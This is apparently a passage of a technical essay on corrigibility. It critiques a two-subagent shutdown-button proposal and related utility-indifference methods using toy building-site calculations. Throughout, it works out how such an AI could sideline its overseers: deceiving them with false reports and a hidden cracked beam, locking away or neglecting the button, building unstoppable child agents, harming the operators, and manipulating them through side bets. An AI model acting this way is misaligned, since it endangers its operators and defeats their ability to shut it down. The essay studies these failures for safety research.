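With the intervention on the button, both subagents would often favor repairing a faulty signal, even if the repair takes work. Suppose the child agent misreads the button one time in ten, subagent 1 gets 0 after a false alarm, and subagent 2 gets the usual −50 after a missed press. V1 is then 0.9 × 90 = 81 and V2 is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5, so subagent 2 vetoes the child agent. A repair that takes 3 units of work and removes the errors raises V1 to 87 and V2 to 5.

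However, subagent 1 cares only about false alarms and subagent 2 only about missed presses. Suppose a filter removes false alarms but makes the child agent miss some real presses. If the default is worth 0 to subagent 2, it would accept a filter that misses up to 1 press in 11. The AI could therefore make the signal less reliable for the operators if subagent 1 had enough bargaining power.

### A guarded button

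After conceding the lottery case, the same commenter argued that the subagents would also protect the button in the wrong way. They have a lot at stake in it, so they would worry about people cutting the wires or standing between the button and the AI's camera, but not about people being unable to press it. The commenter thought both would be very pleased to see it in a "high security vault, surrounded by sensors and no humans".

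Suppose people on the building site sometimes block the camera, so the child agent misreads the button 4 per cent of the time. The AI can cut the errors to 1 per cent by adding another camera for half a unit, or eliminate them by locking the button in a vault for 1 unit.

| Measure | V1 | V2 | Can the operators press the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Another camera | 88.6 | 4.45 | Yes |
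| Vault | 89 | 5 | No |

Both subagents prefer to keep the button in a locked vault. In subagent 2's plans, the button goes down inside the vault, the sensors detect it and the child agent stops, but in reality nobody can get in to press it.

This objection is more serious than the lottery objection because using the do-operator doesn't remove it. The AI wants to keep people away from the button, which prevents presses even though that isn't its aim. The designers could forbid vaults, but they would then have to anticipate other ways of keeping people away, such as moving the button to the top of a crane.

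Another option is to move the intervention further back, to the operators' decision. Subagent 2 would then plan as if the operators had decided to stop the AI. With the button locked away, the operators couldn't act on that decision, so the child agent would keep working and V2 would be −50. Subagent 2 would therefore veto the vault, and the AI would add the camera.

In a separate discussion, one participant considered an AI that treats people's changing desire to shut it down as if coin tosses determined it. Such an AI seemed, at least superficially, to have reason to watch people closely for this desire but no reason to manipulate them about the button. The participant couldn't immediately find a flaw in this reasoning.

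However, this would differ from the design Wentworth and Lorell propose. A decision is harder to define and detect than the position of a button, and the AI might settle for guessing what the operators want. It would also have no more reason than before to tell them what they need to know to decide.

### Influence as a side effect

Because the chance of a press appears in neither V1 nor V2, the subagents have no reason to avoid an action that changes it. Suppose the AI is building with a stoppable child agent and can do the work in several ways:

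| Way of working | V1 | V2 | Actual chance of a press | Compared with working normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 90 | 5 | 10% | n/a |
| Send the operators false reports to reassure them | 88 | 5 | 2% | Worse |
| Work at night, when the roads are clear and the operators are asleep | 93 | 5 | 1% | Better |
| Use explosives, which alarm the operators | 94 | 5 | 60% | Better |
| Melt down the stairs to the button for steel | 95 | 5 | 0% | Better |
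| Dig under the operators' hut, which collapses on them | 97 | 5 | 0% | Better |

The AI doesn't send the false reports, because doing so would lose 2 units without benefiting either subagent. It prefers each of the last four options to working normally because each one gets more building done. If all four are available, it digs under the hut.

V2 is the same throughout because u2 depends only on how the shutdown goes. The designers could make u1 or u2 penalise harm to the operators, and presumably would try to. The operators' safety would then depend on the designers having written the utility functions well, and the button exists in case they did not.

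*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes the same weakness in a simple version of utility indifference. The agent lets people shut it down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off. But it might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources, and would then gain slightly by dismantling the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies a different design, in which an agent makes cars. If the agent makes fewer cars when it presses or disables its own button, the lost production discourages it from doing either. The paper warns that a smart attacker might be able to create conditions that reverse this incentive, and that silently disabling the button would be the more dangerous result for most agents. On the building site, a scrap dealer could reverse the incentive by offering enough for the stairs, even if the AI had no use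 for the steel itself.

A commenter on Thornley's proposal argued that tricking people or hiding things from them is often a good way for an agent to get what it wants, and that avoiding shutdown is a natural side effect. The commenter didn't think "incidental" described this kind of manipulation well.

The same applies to the two-subagent design, because operators can do more than press a button. Suppose the AI discovers a cracked beam. If the operators find out, they will hold back concrete deliveries, which would reduce V1 from 90 to 70. Hiding the crack would reduce V1 by only 2, to 88. Subagent 1 plans as if nobody presses the button, but it still expects the operators to control the concrete, so it has reason to deceive them. The deception also makes them less likely to press the button. Subagent 2 would object only if u2 counted an unreported crack as part of a bad shutdown.

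Operators could also cut the power. If "pressed" refers only to the button, subagent 1 might imagine alarmed operators who push the button, find that it doesn't move, and go to unplug the power cable. It would then be willing to pay for a lock on the cable. Subagent 2 would have no reason to veto the lock, since it expects the AI to shut down when the button goes down.

The designers could avoid this by broadening what they hold fixed. Thorstad defines the problem in terms of a shutdown request instead of a button, and people can make such a request in other ways. If the subagents treated cutting the power as a shutdown request, subagent 1 would plan as if nobody would cut it and would have no use for the lock. It would still have an incentive to hide the cracked beam, because holding back concrete is not a request to shut down.

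Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an AI can also make people reluctant to press the button by making itself indispensable. Suppose its cranes are holding up half a bridge over a busy road. The operators might want the AI to stop but fear what would happen if it did. Subagent 2 has reason to prevent this situation only if u2 accounts for the damage that stopping would cause.

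Whether the design counts as non-manipulative depends on whether the standard is about what motivates the AI or what it does. Soares and colleagues state their requirements in terms of incentives, and working at night because the roads are clear doesn't violate those. Carey and Everitt set a standard for behaviour, which they say is easier to test because nobody needs access to the agent's internals. It has three parts:

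- The agent shuts down whenever people ask it to.
- The agent ensures that the person in charge is vigilant, which means asking for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation, given what that person can observe and what the agent will actually do.
- Shutting the agent down is not harmful in expectation.

Operators who sleep through dangerous work are not vigilant, so the AI could fail this standard without ever trying to avoid them. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference, the older method that also uses do-operators, can meet their standard under certain conditions, one of which is that the resulting behaviour leaves the person in charge vigilant. They note that the method does not encourage the agent to inform people properly. The two-subagent design would need a similar assumption, because neither V1 nor V2 rewards the AI for reporting the cracked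 beam.

### Looking after the button and its operators

Wentworth and Lorell write that they are not trying to make the AI "actively maintain the function of the shutdown button or the human operators".

A commenter asked whether subagent 2 would allow the button to be removed, and whether the hope was that subagent 1 wouldn't bother to remove it. The reply confirmed both points, and also that subagent 2 is there to stop the AI from creating agents that purely maximise u1 and does not help protect the button. But subagent 1 will remove the button if it has a use for the parts.

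The button can also fail through neglect. Suppose its spring is rusting and will eventually seize, and replacing it would take half a unit of work. That would lower V1 by the same amount and leave V2 unchanged, because subagent 2 plans as if the button goes down regardless. The AI therefore doesn't replace the spring. Soares and colleagues would have accepted an agent that at least told its programmers about a broken safety measure, but these subagents have no reason to do that either.

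Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, so they might keep the wire that carries its signal to the AI in perfect condition even after the button has rusted in place. The AI would then correctly read the button as unpressed for as long as it ran.

Since maintenance is not one of the toy model's five requirements, a design could meet them all without giving the AI a reason to replace the spring. Someone else would still have to maintain the button, and the AI might make that difficult by melting down the stairs.

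*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a button that relies less on the agent to maintain it. A human-run control centre regularly sends the agent messages, signed with a secret key, that permit it to keep pursuing its ordinary goal. A process inside the agent checks for these messages and treats their absence as a button press. To forge them, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the centre's key.

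Combining this with the two-subagent design would make many accidents safer. Subagent 1 would plan as if the messages kept arriving, so it would see no reason to maintain the aerial. If the aerial fell down, the messages would stop and the AI would shut down. Subagent 2 would veto a child agent that didn't check for the messages, because such a child would keep running after they stopped.

It would not protect the operators, though. In the published version, the centre keeps sending messages until people tell it to stop. If the hut collapsed on everyone who could give that instruction, the AI would keep receiving permission. The designers could require a person to approve each message, so that the AI would stop if nobody was left to approve them. But subagent 1 would still plan as if the messages kept coming, so it would have no more reason than before to avoid digging under the hut.

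## Costs of acting on false beliefs about the button

Both subagents plan as if the button's state did not depend on the people who press it. This assumption removes the obvious motive for manipulation, but it is false, and an agent that acts on it can do worse as a result. The problem predates the 2024 design. Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to Jessica Taylor, who discussed its weaknesses in a 2016 post, *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*.

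### Taylor's two problems

Taylor describes a single agent with a task utility and a shutdown utility. Very rarely, a hidden mechanism jams the button or presses it, and the agent cares only about these rare cases. It has no reason to make people push the button or to stop them, because pushing has no effect in those cases.

One problem is that the agent will accept bad bets. It will take bets that make sense only if the button's position is unrelated to whether anyone wanted to press it, because the two are unrelated in the cases that matter to the agent. Someone with more ordinary beliefs can offer it such bets.

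Taylor credits the other problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it fails to go down, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Bombs would interfere with the task, so the agent prefers a plan that keeps people from using them, for instance by psychological manipulation.

Subagent 1 in the 2024 design has the same motive. It plans as if the button stays up, but it doesn't assume that the operators are content. This changes an earlier result for the building site, where the AI had no use for false reports to reassure the operators because the reports would lose 2 units and gain nothing. Suppose that operators who find the button jammed would wreck the cranes, which would lower subagent 1's payoff by 70:

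| | Work normally | Send false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operators try to stop the AI | 10% | 2% |
| V1 if they give up when the button fails | 90 | 88 |
| V1 if they wreck the cranes instead | 83 | 86.6 |
| V2 | 5 | 5 |

The AI now sends the reports. Subagent 2 doesn't object, because it plans for the button being pressed, after which the AI stops and nobody needs to touch the cranes. In reality the button works, so the operators would have pressed it and left the cranes alone. The AI deceives them to avoid a fight that would never have happened, and this lowers the real chance of a press from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. With these numbers, the reports are worthwhile whenever the operators would do more than 25 units of damage.

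Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this brittle and unrealistic. It would also deny them another way to stop the agent in the one situation where they need it. As with the power cable, the designers could hold more than the button fixed, but they would have to think of everything that angry operators might do.

Taylor doesn't discuss the opposite case, but similar reasoning applies to subagent 2. It plans as if the button will be pressed, even though the operators are 90 per cent likely to want the work to continue. Operators whose machines stop for no apparent reason will try to restart them. If u2 rewards staying off, subagent 2 has a reason to make restarting difficult.

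Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the cases that actually occur, which makes it misjudge how a button press is related to people's intentions. She thought a form of utility indifference without causal counterfactuals would be better, but was unsure whether one exists.

If the designers intervened on the operators' decision instead of the button, the AI would know that presses follow decisions, but it would still misjudge how decisions depend on events on the site, such as the discovery of a cracked beam.

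### A bet against the AI

Taylor raised the problem of bad bets again in the comments under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. An outsider who knows that button presses follow intentions could win money from an agent that treats the two as independent.

Suppose the operators are 10 per cent likely to push the button, and the button works perfectly. A bookmaker offers the AI a bet on whether the button's position will match what the operators do. If it matches, the AI pays the bookmaker $1,000. The bookmaker pays the AI $11,000 if the operators push the button and it stays up, or if it goes down without being pushed.

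| What happens | The AI receives | Real probability | Subagent 1 plans with | Subagent 2 plans with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pushes, button stays up | −$1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Operators push, button goes down | −$1,000 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Operators push, button stays up | $11,000 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Nobody pushes, button goes down | $11,000 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Average | | −$1,000 | $200 | $9,800 |

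Both subagents accept the bet if both have a use for money. Subagent 1 could buy steel with it, and subagent 2 could pay a crew to secure the site after a shutdown. If money had no value under u2, subagent 2 would be indifferent to the bet and still wouldn't veto it.

The AI is certain to lose $1,000. If it keeps an accurate model of the world, that model predicts the loss, but neither subagent plans with it. Even if the button jammed once in every 100 pushes, the AI would lose $988 on average.

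Losing the bet repeatedly doesn't teach the AI to refuse it. Suppose people can press the button every hour, with the same 10 per cent chance each time, and the bookmaker repeats the offer. After nine losses, the AI has excellent evidence that the operators control the button. But the tenth bet is about whether the button will be pressed next time, and every subagent still assumes that an intervention will determine this, so the AI takes the bet again.

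Even if the designers forbade gambling, ordinary business contracts could contain the same bet. For example, Subagent 1 would pay up to $1,100 for an insurance policy that pays $11,000 if the operators push the button and it jams. An insurer who had tested the button and found that it works would gladly sell the policy, expecting never to pay out.

Bets with outsiders might also give the AI a reason to manipulate the button, which may be worse than losing money. Wentworth and Lorell could not rule this out, and a small change to the terms produces such a reason. Suppose the bookmaker agrees to call off the bet if the button goes down. Subagent 2 then expects no gain or loss from the bet, while subagent 1 still expects $200. If the AI first frightens the operators, so that they are 60 per cent likely to push, subagent 1 expects 0.6 × $11,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $6,200. It will agree to frighten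 them if doing so costs less than the extra $6,000, and subagent 2 will not object if the shutdown goes equally well. But when the operators push, the button does go down, so the bookmaker owes nothing.

An outsider could get the AI to provoke its own shutdown by promising money in a case that never arises. A promise to pay if the button goes down without being pushed would have the opposite effect, giving subagent 2 a reason to keep the human operators from pushing it. The do-operators remove the subagents' interest in the button's position but not in what the human operators do, and a bet can make any amount of money depend on those actions.

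Wentworth replied to Taylor that the losses did not necessarily rule out the design, since he expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in at least some ways. He still wanted to avoid this inefficiency, and he had no argument that corrigible behaviour requires it.

### A third subagent with accurate beliefs

Wentworth would first try to repair this by adding a subagent that plans with the original model of the world, without a do-operator. Its only goal would be to make money on the AI's internal betting market, regardless of what the AI does, and its trades should bring the AI's probabilities into line with reality.

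This third subagent, the trader, knows that the button's position will match what the operators do. Subagent 1 will pay up to $1,100 for a claim to $11,000 if the operators push the button and it stays up. The trader expects never to pay out, so it can sell the claim for $50. Subagent 1 then has no reason to accept the bookmaker's terms, and the money stays inside the AI. But the trader would need plenty of funds. Subagent 1 considers the claim such a bargain at $50 that it will want as many as it can get, and it will go back to outsiders once the trader can't credibly promise to cover more.

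The trader could also remove the motive for sending false reports. Subagent 1 wanted to reassure the operators because it feared losing 70 units if they wrecked the cranes. If it can insure itself against that loss by giving up almost nothing, working normally is worth about 90 again, while sending false reports is worth 88.

But if insurance is cheap, subagent 1 has an incentive to buy too much. Suppose it buys cover worth 200 units for a loss of 70. It then gets 90 if the operators are content and 220 if they push the button and wreck the cranes. Its average rises from 103 when they are 10 per cent likely to push to 168 when they are 60 per cent likely, so it now has an incentive to alarm them into pushing. The designers would have to limit the cover to the actual loss.

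Wentworth left open whether the trader itself would lead the AI to influence the button, saying he had no good argument either way. The answer seems to depend on what the trader can buy and sell.

Suppose a trader can trade claims on whether the button is pressed. The whole agent's probability of a press reflects the subagents' bargaining power, so the price in the internal market might imply a 30 per cent chance when the real chance is 10 per cent. The trader pays 70 units for claims that will be worth 100 if the button is not pressed, and expects to get 90 back. If the AI sends the false reports, the real chance of a press falls to 2 per cent and the trader expects 98, which is 8 more. Where the operators would not wreck anything, the reports cost subagent 1 only 2 units, so the trader can offer it 3 to agree and keep the other 5. The AI then sends the reports, although the trader's only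 interest in them is the money.

Designers could stop the trader from paying for actions. They would also have to keep its prices from influencing the AI's first action, because an AI that weighted u1 and u2 by the real chance of a button press would again have a reason to change that chance. Designers could safely use the prices only to judge bets, but signing an insurance policy is both a bet and an action.

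Another restriction would let the trader sell only claims on a mismatch between what the operators do and the state of the button. These claims would never pay out, whatever the operators did. If the operators were 10 per cent likely to push the button, and the trader sold each subagent one claim to $11,000 at the highest price that subagent would accept, it would collect $1,100 from subagent 1 and $9,900 from subagent 2, for a total of $11,000. If the operators were 60 per cent likely to push, it would collect $6,600 and $4,400, the same total. But if it sold two claims to subagent 1 for every one to subagent 2, its income would rise from $12,100 to $17,600 when the operators became alarmed and the chance of a push rose from 10 to 60 per cent. So the restriction works only if the trader must also sell equally to both subagents, or cannot affect what the AI does.

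### The capability penalty

One commenter cited Taylor's bad bets as a reason to think that the design breaks the rules of the problem. In the commenter's view, making an agent shutdownable should not make it less capable, and taking bad actions because of false beliefs would count as being less capable. The commenter contrasted the design with the 2015 work of Soares and colleagues, who tried to get the right behaviour by designing the utility function and left the agent's beliefs accurate.

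An agent's losses depend on which cases it plans for, regardless of whether the designers distort its beliefs or its utilities. Taylor's agent has accurate beliefs too. It knows that the hidden mechanism almost never acts, but it takes the bad bets anyway because it cares only about the cases in which the mechanism does act. Carey and Everitt make a similar observation about ordinary utility indifference, under which the agent chooses its first action as if no shutdown instruction could come. That agent would turn down the bookmaker, however, because it conditions on an unpressed button and infers that nobody pushed it.

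The objection does identify a real tension with the requirement that the agent otherwise maximises u1, because the AI incurs losses even when no bookmaker is around. Suppose that preparing for an orderly shutdown takes 3 units of work a day and saves 5 units if a shutdown comes, and that the subagents' agreement gives them equal weight. The AI then prepares every day. If people press the button on one day in 100, and the designers value a unit of either utility equally, preparing every day loses them an average of 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 2.92 units a day.

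Avoiding some of that loss would mean giving up the design's main advantage. If the AI scaled its preparations to the real chance of a press, that chance would again affect the value of its plans, and the AI would have a reason to change it. Designers might also be happy for an AI to prepare too much. The $1,000 lost to the bookmaker is harder to justify, because losing it doesn't make shutdown any safer.

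Another commenter worried that it might be hard to keep the subagents so mistaken about the chance of a shutdown, and that the mistake might distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. The do-operator wouldn't distort other beliefs, but a subagent that came to believe the button would stay up might look for an explanation and conclude that someone had cut the wire or that the operators had gone home. A system that learns from experience might also correct the mistake. A third commenter said that one of the central remaining problems is that nobody knows how to build a real agent that won't override the false beliefs its designers gave it.

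### Planning after the button moves the wrong way

The same commenter raised a puzzle about what happens after the AI looks at the button. Subagent 1 has planned as if the button stays up, so if it sees the button go down, it has to keep working in a world that contradicts its assumption.

If the camera never makes mistakes, subagent 1 has given zero probability to a reading that shows the button down. Updating on that reading would mean dividing by zero, so the subagent's formula no longer defines what it should expect. If the camera is wrong once in 1,000 readings, the formula does give an answer, but subagent 1 then plans as if the camera must be wrong, and therefore as if the AI were about to shut down by mistake. An accurate reasoner who had put the chance of a press at 10 per cent would, after the same reading, be about 99 per cent sure that the button was down.

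One commenter in the discussion traced the oddity to causal decision theory in general, which evaluates each action by what it would cause. A driver who is sure that she will turn left can still work out what would happen if she turned right. She imagines setting her action from outside, without ever believing that she will turn right. Similarly, subagent 1 can calculate what would follow from an unpressed button while the AI's actual beliefs allow for a press. If the button is then pressed, this contradicts an assumption in the calculation, not a belief. The commenter thought this was part of the answer, but was not sure how the rest carried over to the new design.

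The comparison with the driver is limited because she chooses her own action and can stop considering the right turn once she has turned left. The subagents make assumptions about whether other people press the button, so an assumption can stay wrong even after everyone has seen the result. Treating it as an assumption rather than a belief also doesn't protect the AI from the bookmaker, who wins because the AI acts on it, whether or not the AI believes it.

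The puzzle does not interfere with the shutdown itself if the handover contract removes subagent 1's vote as soon as the AI reads the button as pressed. The contract must depend on that reading because, if it required both subagents to agree that the button was really pressed, subagent 1 would attribute the reading to a camera error and never agree.

Relying on causal reasoning also has known failures, as a reply elsewhere in the thread conceded. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both the box and the prize, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Players who follow it therefore find the closed box empty.

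On the building site, a supplier might run an accurate simulation and send extra steel only if the simulated button stays up. Subagent 1 fixes the real button but not the simulated one, so it plans for a 90 per cent chance of steel, even though the steel always comes when the button stays up. It might therefore waste money on a substitute. The reply suggested borrowing from functional decision theory, which treats a choice as also settling every accurate simulation of that choice. Each subagent would then fix the button in all its simulated copies as well as on the site, and subagent 1 would expect the steel. But the bookmaker could still win, because the operators' decision to push is a cause of the button's position, not a copy of it.

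## Comparison with earlier utility indifference methods

The two subagents accept the same bad bets as Taylor's causally indifferent agent because they maximise almost the same quantity. Tom Everitt, who studies indifference methods with Ryan Carey, noticed the resemblance in a comment under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. By comparing the formulas, we can separate the effects of the do-operators from those of the negotiation.

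### Compensating the agent for a press

Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues adapted it to the shutdown button. The agent receives u1 if the button stays unpressed. If someone presses it, the agent receives u2 plus a bonus that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[u1 | a, unpressed] − E[u2 | a, pressed]

Carey and Everitt set the method out this way, apart from what looks like a misprint in the last line of their algorithm, which adds the bonus to u1 instead of u2. If the action leads to a press with probability p, the agent expects

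(1 − p) × E[u1 | a, unpressed] + p × (E[u2 | a, pressed] + f(a)) = E[u1 | a, unpressed]

The probability no longer multiplies either branch, so the agent has no reason to trade some u1 for a different chance of a press. But the bonus also refunds any damage that the first action does to the shutdown. The two child agents from the building site illustrate this:

| Child agent | u1 if unpressed | u2 if pressed | Bonus | Total if pressed |
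|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | 90 | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Unstoppable | 100 | −50 | 150 | 100 |

The agent builds the unstoppable system. If the shutdown button were pressed, the agent would shut itself down but leave the cranes running, and the larger bonus would make up for the bad shutdown. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent need not preserve equipment that would be used only in a shutdown.

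They prove that the method can still work under four conditions:

- The behaviour it selects leaves the person in charge vigilant.
- The agent can still obey after whatever first action the method selects.
- Every policy leaves some chance of each instruction.
- Shutting the agent down is never harmful in expectation.

Even then, the guarantee covers only instructions that the operators actually give. If the operators would never press the button on a Sunday, an agent that ignored Sunday presses could meet this weaker standard.

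### Two versions with the do-operator

A comment under the proposal quotes a different formula and credits it to "nate", presumably Nate Soares. With V1 and V2 as before, the agent receives

u1 + V2 if the button is unpressed

u2 + V1 if the button is pressed

In each case, the agent gets the realized value of one utility plus the expected value of the other as compensation, so both branches appear to be worth V1 + V2. This fixes the fault in the table above, because a bad shutdown now lowers the agent's score even if nobody presses the button. The stoppable child agent scores 90 + 5 = 95 and the unstoppable one scores 100 − 50 = 50.

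The two branches are not always worth V1 + V2, however. The calculation here is a reconstruction. Write C1 for the expected u1 given that the button turns out unpressed, and C2 for the expected u2 given that it turns out pressed. Then the agent expects

V1 + V2 + (1 − p)(C1 − V1) + p(C2 − V2)

The extra terms vanish if conditioning on the button gives the same values as intervening on it. This holds when no cause of a button press affects u1 or u2 except through the press. A cracked beam violates this condition because it makes the operators more likely to press the button and also lowers the building's value.

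When the condition fails, the agent can profit by linking the button to good or bad news. Two earlier cases show how: the coin toss with the arm that presses the button on tails, and the paperclip lottery, in which the agent controls the button in scenario C. (For the coin, let u2 be 0 throughout, and suppose that nobody else would press the button.)

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Soares's version | V1 + V2 |
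|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: watch | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin: build the arm | 1/2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Lottery: press the button in C | 2/3 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Lottery: leave it unpressed in C | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0 |

With the arm in place, tails leads to a button press, and the agent receives V1 = 5 as compensation instead of nothing. In the lottery, leaving the button unpressed in C gives the agent the actual u1, which is unusually high, and replaces the unusually low u2 with its average. Using do-operators in the compensation is therefore not enough, because which of its two utilities the agent receives still depends on whether the button is actually pressed.

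Taylor's causal indifference avoids this because only the rare cases in which the hidden mechanism acts affect the score. The mechanism has a tiny chance ε of jamming the button up and the same chance of pressing it. The agent receives q × u1 in the first case, (1 − q) × u2 in the second, and nothing otherwise. Its expected score is

ε × (q × V1 + (1 − q) × V2)

The factor ε is the same for every plan, so the agent maximises qV1 + (1 − q)V2. When q is one half, it is indifferent between the two options in each case in the table, and any small penalty for building the arm would stop it from doing so.

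Taylor also expected such an agent to gather resources before the button's state is settled and to put off important decisions until it knows which utility to pursue. A careful planner would do the same, but gathering resources would also make an agent with a badly written u1 harder to control.

Taylor noted that the design becomes a variant of ordinary utility indifference when q is very close to 1. At q = 0.9, the unstoppable child agent scores 85 and the stoppable one 81.5, so the problem that utility indifference has with child agents returns.

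### Agreements as weighted sums

Taylor chose the weights by hand, whereas the two subagents set theirs by bargaining. Critch's theorem implies that their agreement amounts to a weighted sum of their utilities. A short geometric argument, again a reconstruction, makes the link with Taylor's formula exact.

Each plan can be shown as a point on a graph, with V1 on the horizontal axis and V2 on the vertical axis. If the subagents can agree to a lottery between two plans, with odds that both accept and an outcome that doesn't depend on the button, they can reach any point on the line between those plans. The set of attainable points is therefore convex.

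An efficient agreement lies on the upper right edge of this region, because any point above it and to the right would be better for both subagents. Since the edge has no dents, a straight line can touch it at the agreement and leave every attainable point on or below the line. This line joins all the points with the same value of

λV1 + (1 − λ)V2

for some λ between 0 and 1. No attainable point has a higher value, so the agreement maximises this sum. With q = λ, it is also a best plan for Taylor's agent.

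Without lotteries, an efficient plan may not maximize any weighted sum of the two subagents' utilities. Suppose the only plans were worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to the subagents. The middle plan is efficient, but one of the others has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. If the subagents can toss a coin between the two extremes, each expects 5, so the middle plan is no longer efficient.

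Conversely, every plan that maximises the sum is efficient if λ is strictly between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, V1 has no weight, so the sum is the same for the stoppable child agent and for the same child agent with wasteful measures against the operators, since V2 is 5 for both.

For the building site, the stoppable child agent has the highest sum when λ is between 0 and 11/13 (about 0.85), and the unstoppable one has the highest sum above that. A causally indifferent agent with equal weights would therefore choose the same child agent as two subagents bargaining under Nash's rule, without any negotiation. The protection against direct manipulation also comes from the do-operators, which Taylor's agent already had.

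### What causal indifference secures

Because of this link, much of what is true of causal indifference is also true of the two-subagent design. Carey and Everitt analyse the version with equal weights, V1 + V2, and a shutdown utility of −k if the agent or any of its child agents fails to shut down, and 0 otherwise. If k is large enough, such an agent meets their three-part standard provided that some policy is obedient and that the behaviour the method selects leaves the person in charge vigilant and makes shutdown safe.

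The first condition is much weaker than its counterpart for the compensation method, which required the agent to be able to obey after whatever first action the method picked. Here, it is enough that some first action keeps obedience possible, because the agent has a reason to choose that action. If it created an unstoppable child agent, it would lose k units under do(pressed), regardless of how likely anyone was to press the button.

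The do-operator also makes the agent obey instructions that would never normally come. For example, the agent prepares for a button press on Sunday even if the operators never work on Sundays. Subagent 2 has the same reason to prepare.

Neither method rewards the agent for informing people, and Carey and Everitt describe a case in which vigilance fails. In their example, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also earns the agent a small reward. A causally indifferent agent manipulates the person to get this reward, then obeys whatever instruction it receives. Sometimes the manipulated person wants a shutdown but doesn't ask for one, which gives them a utility of −4. Their average utility is −1/4, which is lower than they would get from an immediate shutdown.

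Two subagents would do the same, since the manipulation raises V1 slightly and leaves V2 unchanged. Changing λ doesn't help either, because no positive weight on V1 makes the manipulation a loss.

Carey and Everitt suggest adding other methods to keep people vigilant, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or training the agent to explain a plan's consequences. These methods would be as useful to the two-subagent design as to Taylor's.

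### What the veto and the bargaining add

Negotiation changes how the weights respond to circumstances. Suppose the AI moves to a larger site where all the building work is worth ten times as much, but the consequences of a failed shutdown are the same. The stoppable child agent is now worth 900 to subagent 1 and the unstoppable one 1,000. An agent with equal weights scores them at 452.5 and 475, so it builds the unstoppable one. Subagent 2 would still veto it, because its value to subagent 2 is −50, which is less than 0.

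The veto guarantees each subagent a minimum utility, regardless of how much the other stands to gain. With Taylor's formula, a large enough gain in u1 can outweigh any loss in u2.

Bargaining can also adjust λ. Under Nash's rule, one suitable pair of weights comes from the subagents' gains:

λ : (1 − λ) = (V2 − d2) : (V1 − d1)

On the original site, where the default is worth nothing to either subagent, the ratio is 5 to 90 and λ is about 0.053. On the larger site, the ratio is 5 to 900 and λ is about 0.0055. The weight on u1 falls almost tenfold when the stakes in u1 rise tenfold, so the AI still builds the stoppable child agent. Designers who used a fixed q would have to notice the change in stakes and correct for it themselves.

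Designers could instead choose a penalty so large that no amount of building work would outweigh it. Carey and Everitt's proof gives a sufficient size. Let η be the absolute value of the highest u1 that the agent can expect with the button unpressed, and let m be the smallest non-zero chance of a failed shutdown under any policy, which exists because Carey and Everitt consider only finitely many policies. If η is at least one half, any k above 2η/m is enough, as long as it also meets their condition on vigilance and caution. For example, if η is 1,000 and m is one in 1,000, the threshold is 2 million. Designers would have to estimate both η and m, and their estimate of η could become too low if the machine found a much more valuable project.

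This simple u2 doesn't suit the two-subagent design because, like A.H.'s, it can give an idle machine the top score. Subagent 2 would also veto the slightest risk. With k at 2 million, a stop command that failed once in a million presses would be worth −2 to subagent 2, so subagent 2 would block 900 units of work. An equal-weight agent would accept the risk and do the work.

Taylor's agent, with only one planner, does avoid the difficulties that negotiation brings with the default action, threats and binding contracts.

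### The independence objection

If the subagents' agreement maximises a weighted sum, the AI as a whole should behave like an ordinary expected utility maximiser. A commenter on the proposal argued that it does not, because it violates independence, one of the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. It follows that a lottery between two options can never be better than both of them.

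The commenter thought that the AI would prefer leaving the button press to chance over being certain of either outcome. Presumably, this is because each subagent would have a chance of getting the outcome it wants, while certainty would leave one of them with nothing. But if the do-operators are taken literally, this reason doesn't apply, because V1 and V2 don't depend on how the button's state is decided.

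An AI built this way can violate the independence axiom when it is offered a lottery between plans. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to subagent 1 and −5 to subagent 2, another is worth −5 and 10, and the default is worth 0 to both. If only one of the plans is offered, one subagent vetoes it and the AI takes the default. But a fair coin toss between the plans is worth 2.5 to each subagent, so both accept it. The AI therefore prefers the default to either plan, but prefers the coin toss to the default.

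The reply to the commenter was that such a choice would be only one of many things the subagents negotiate over. They might settle on a definite option in one choice and compensate for it in another. If the AI will face the first plan today and the second tomorrow, the subagents can agree to carry out both, and each gains 5 overall without a coin toss. The same reply traced the AI's "probability" of a press to the subagents' bargaining power. As the two building sites show, that number also depends on the units of u1 and u2, so it is a probability only in a formal sense.

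The reply is right when the subagents have enough to trade, but the objection still applies to a single decision with nothing to offer in return. Trading also weakens the veto. Suppose the AI has 11 similar building jobs and could build ten stoppable child agents and one unstoppable one. Subagent 2 would get 10 × 5 − 50 = 0, the same as from doing nothing, and subagent 1 would get 1,000 instead of the 990 it would get from 11 stoppable ones. This is the same as the 1 in 11 gamble, except that the AI is certain to build an unstoppable agent. To prevent such deals, the designers would have to apply the veto to each job separately and accept that the AI will sometimes violate independence.

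### The dispute over Holtman's method

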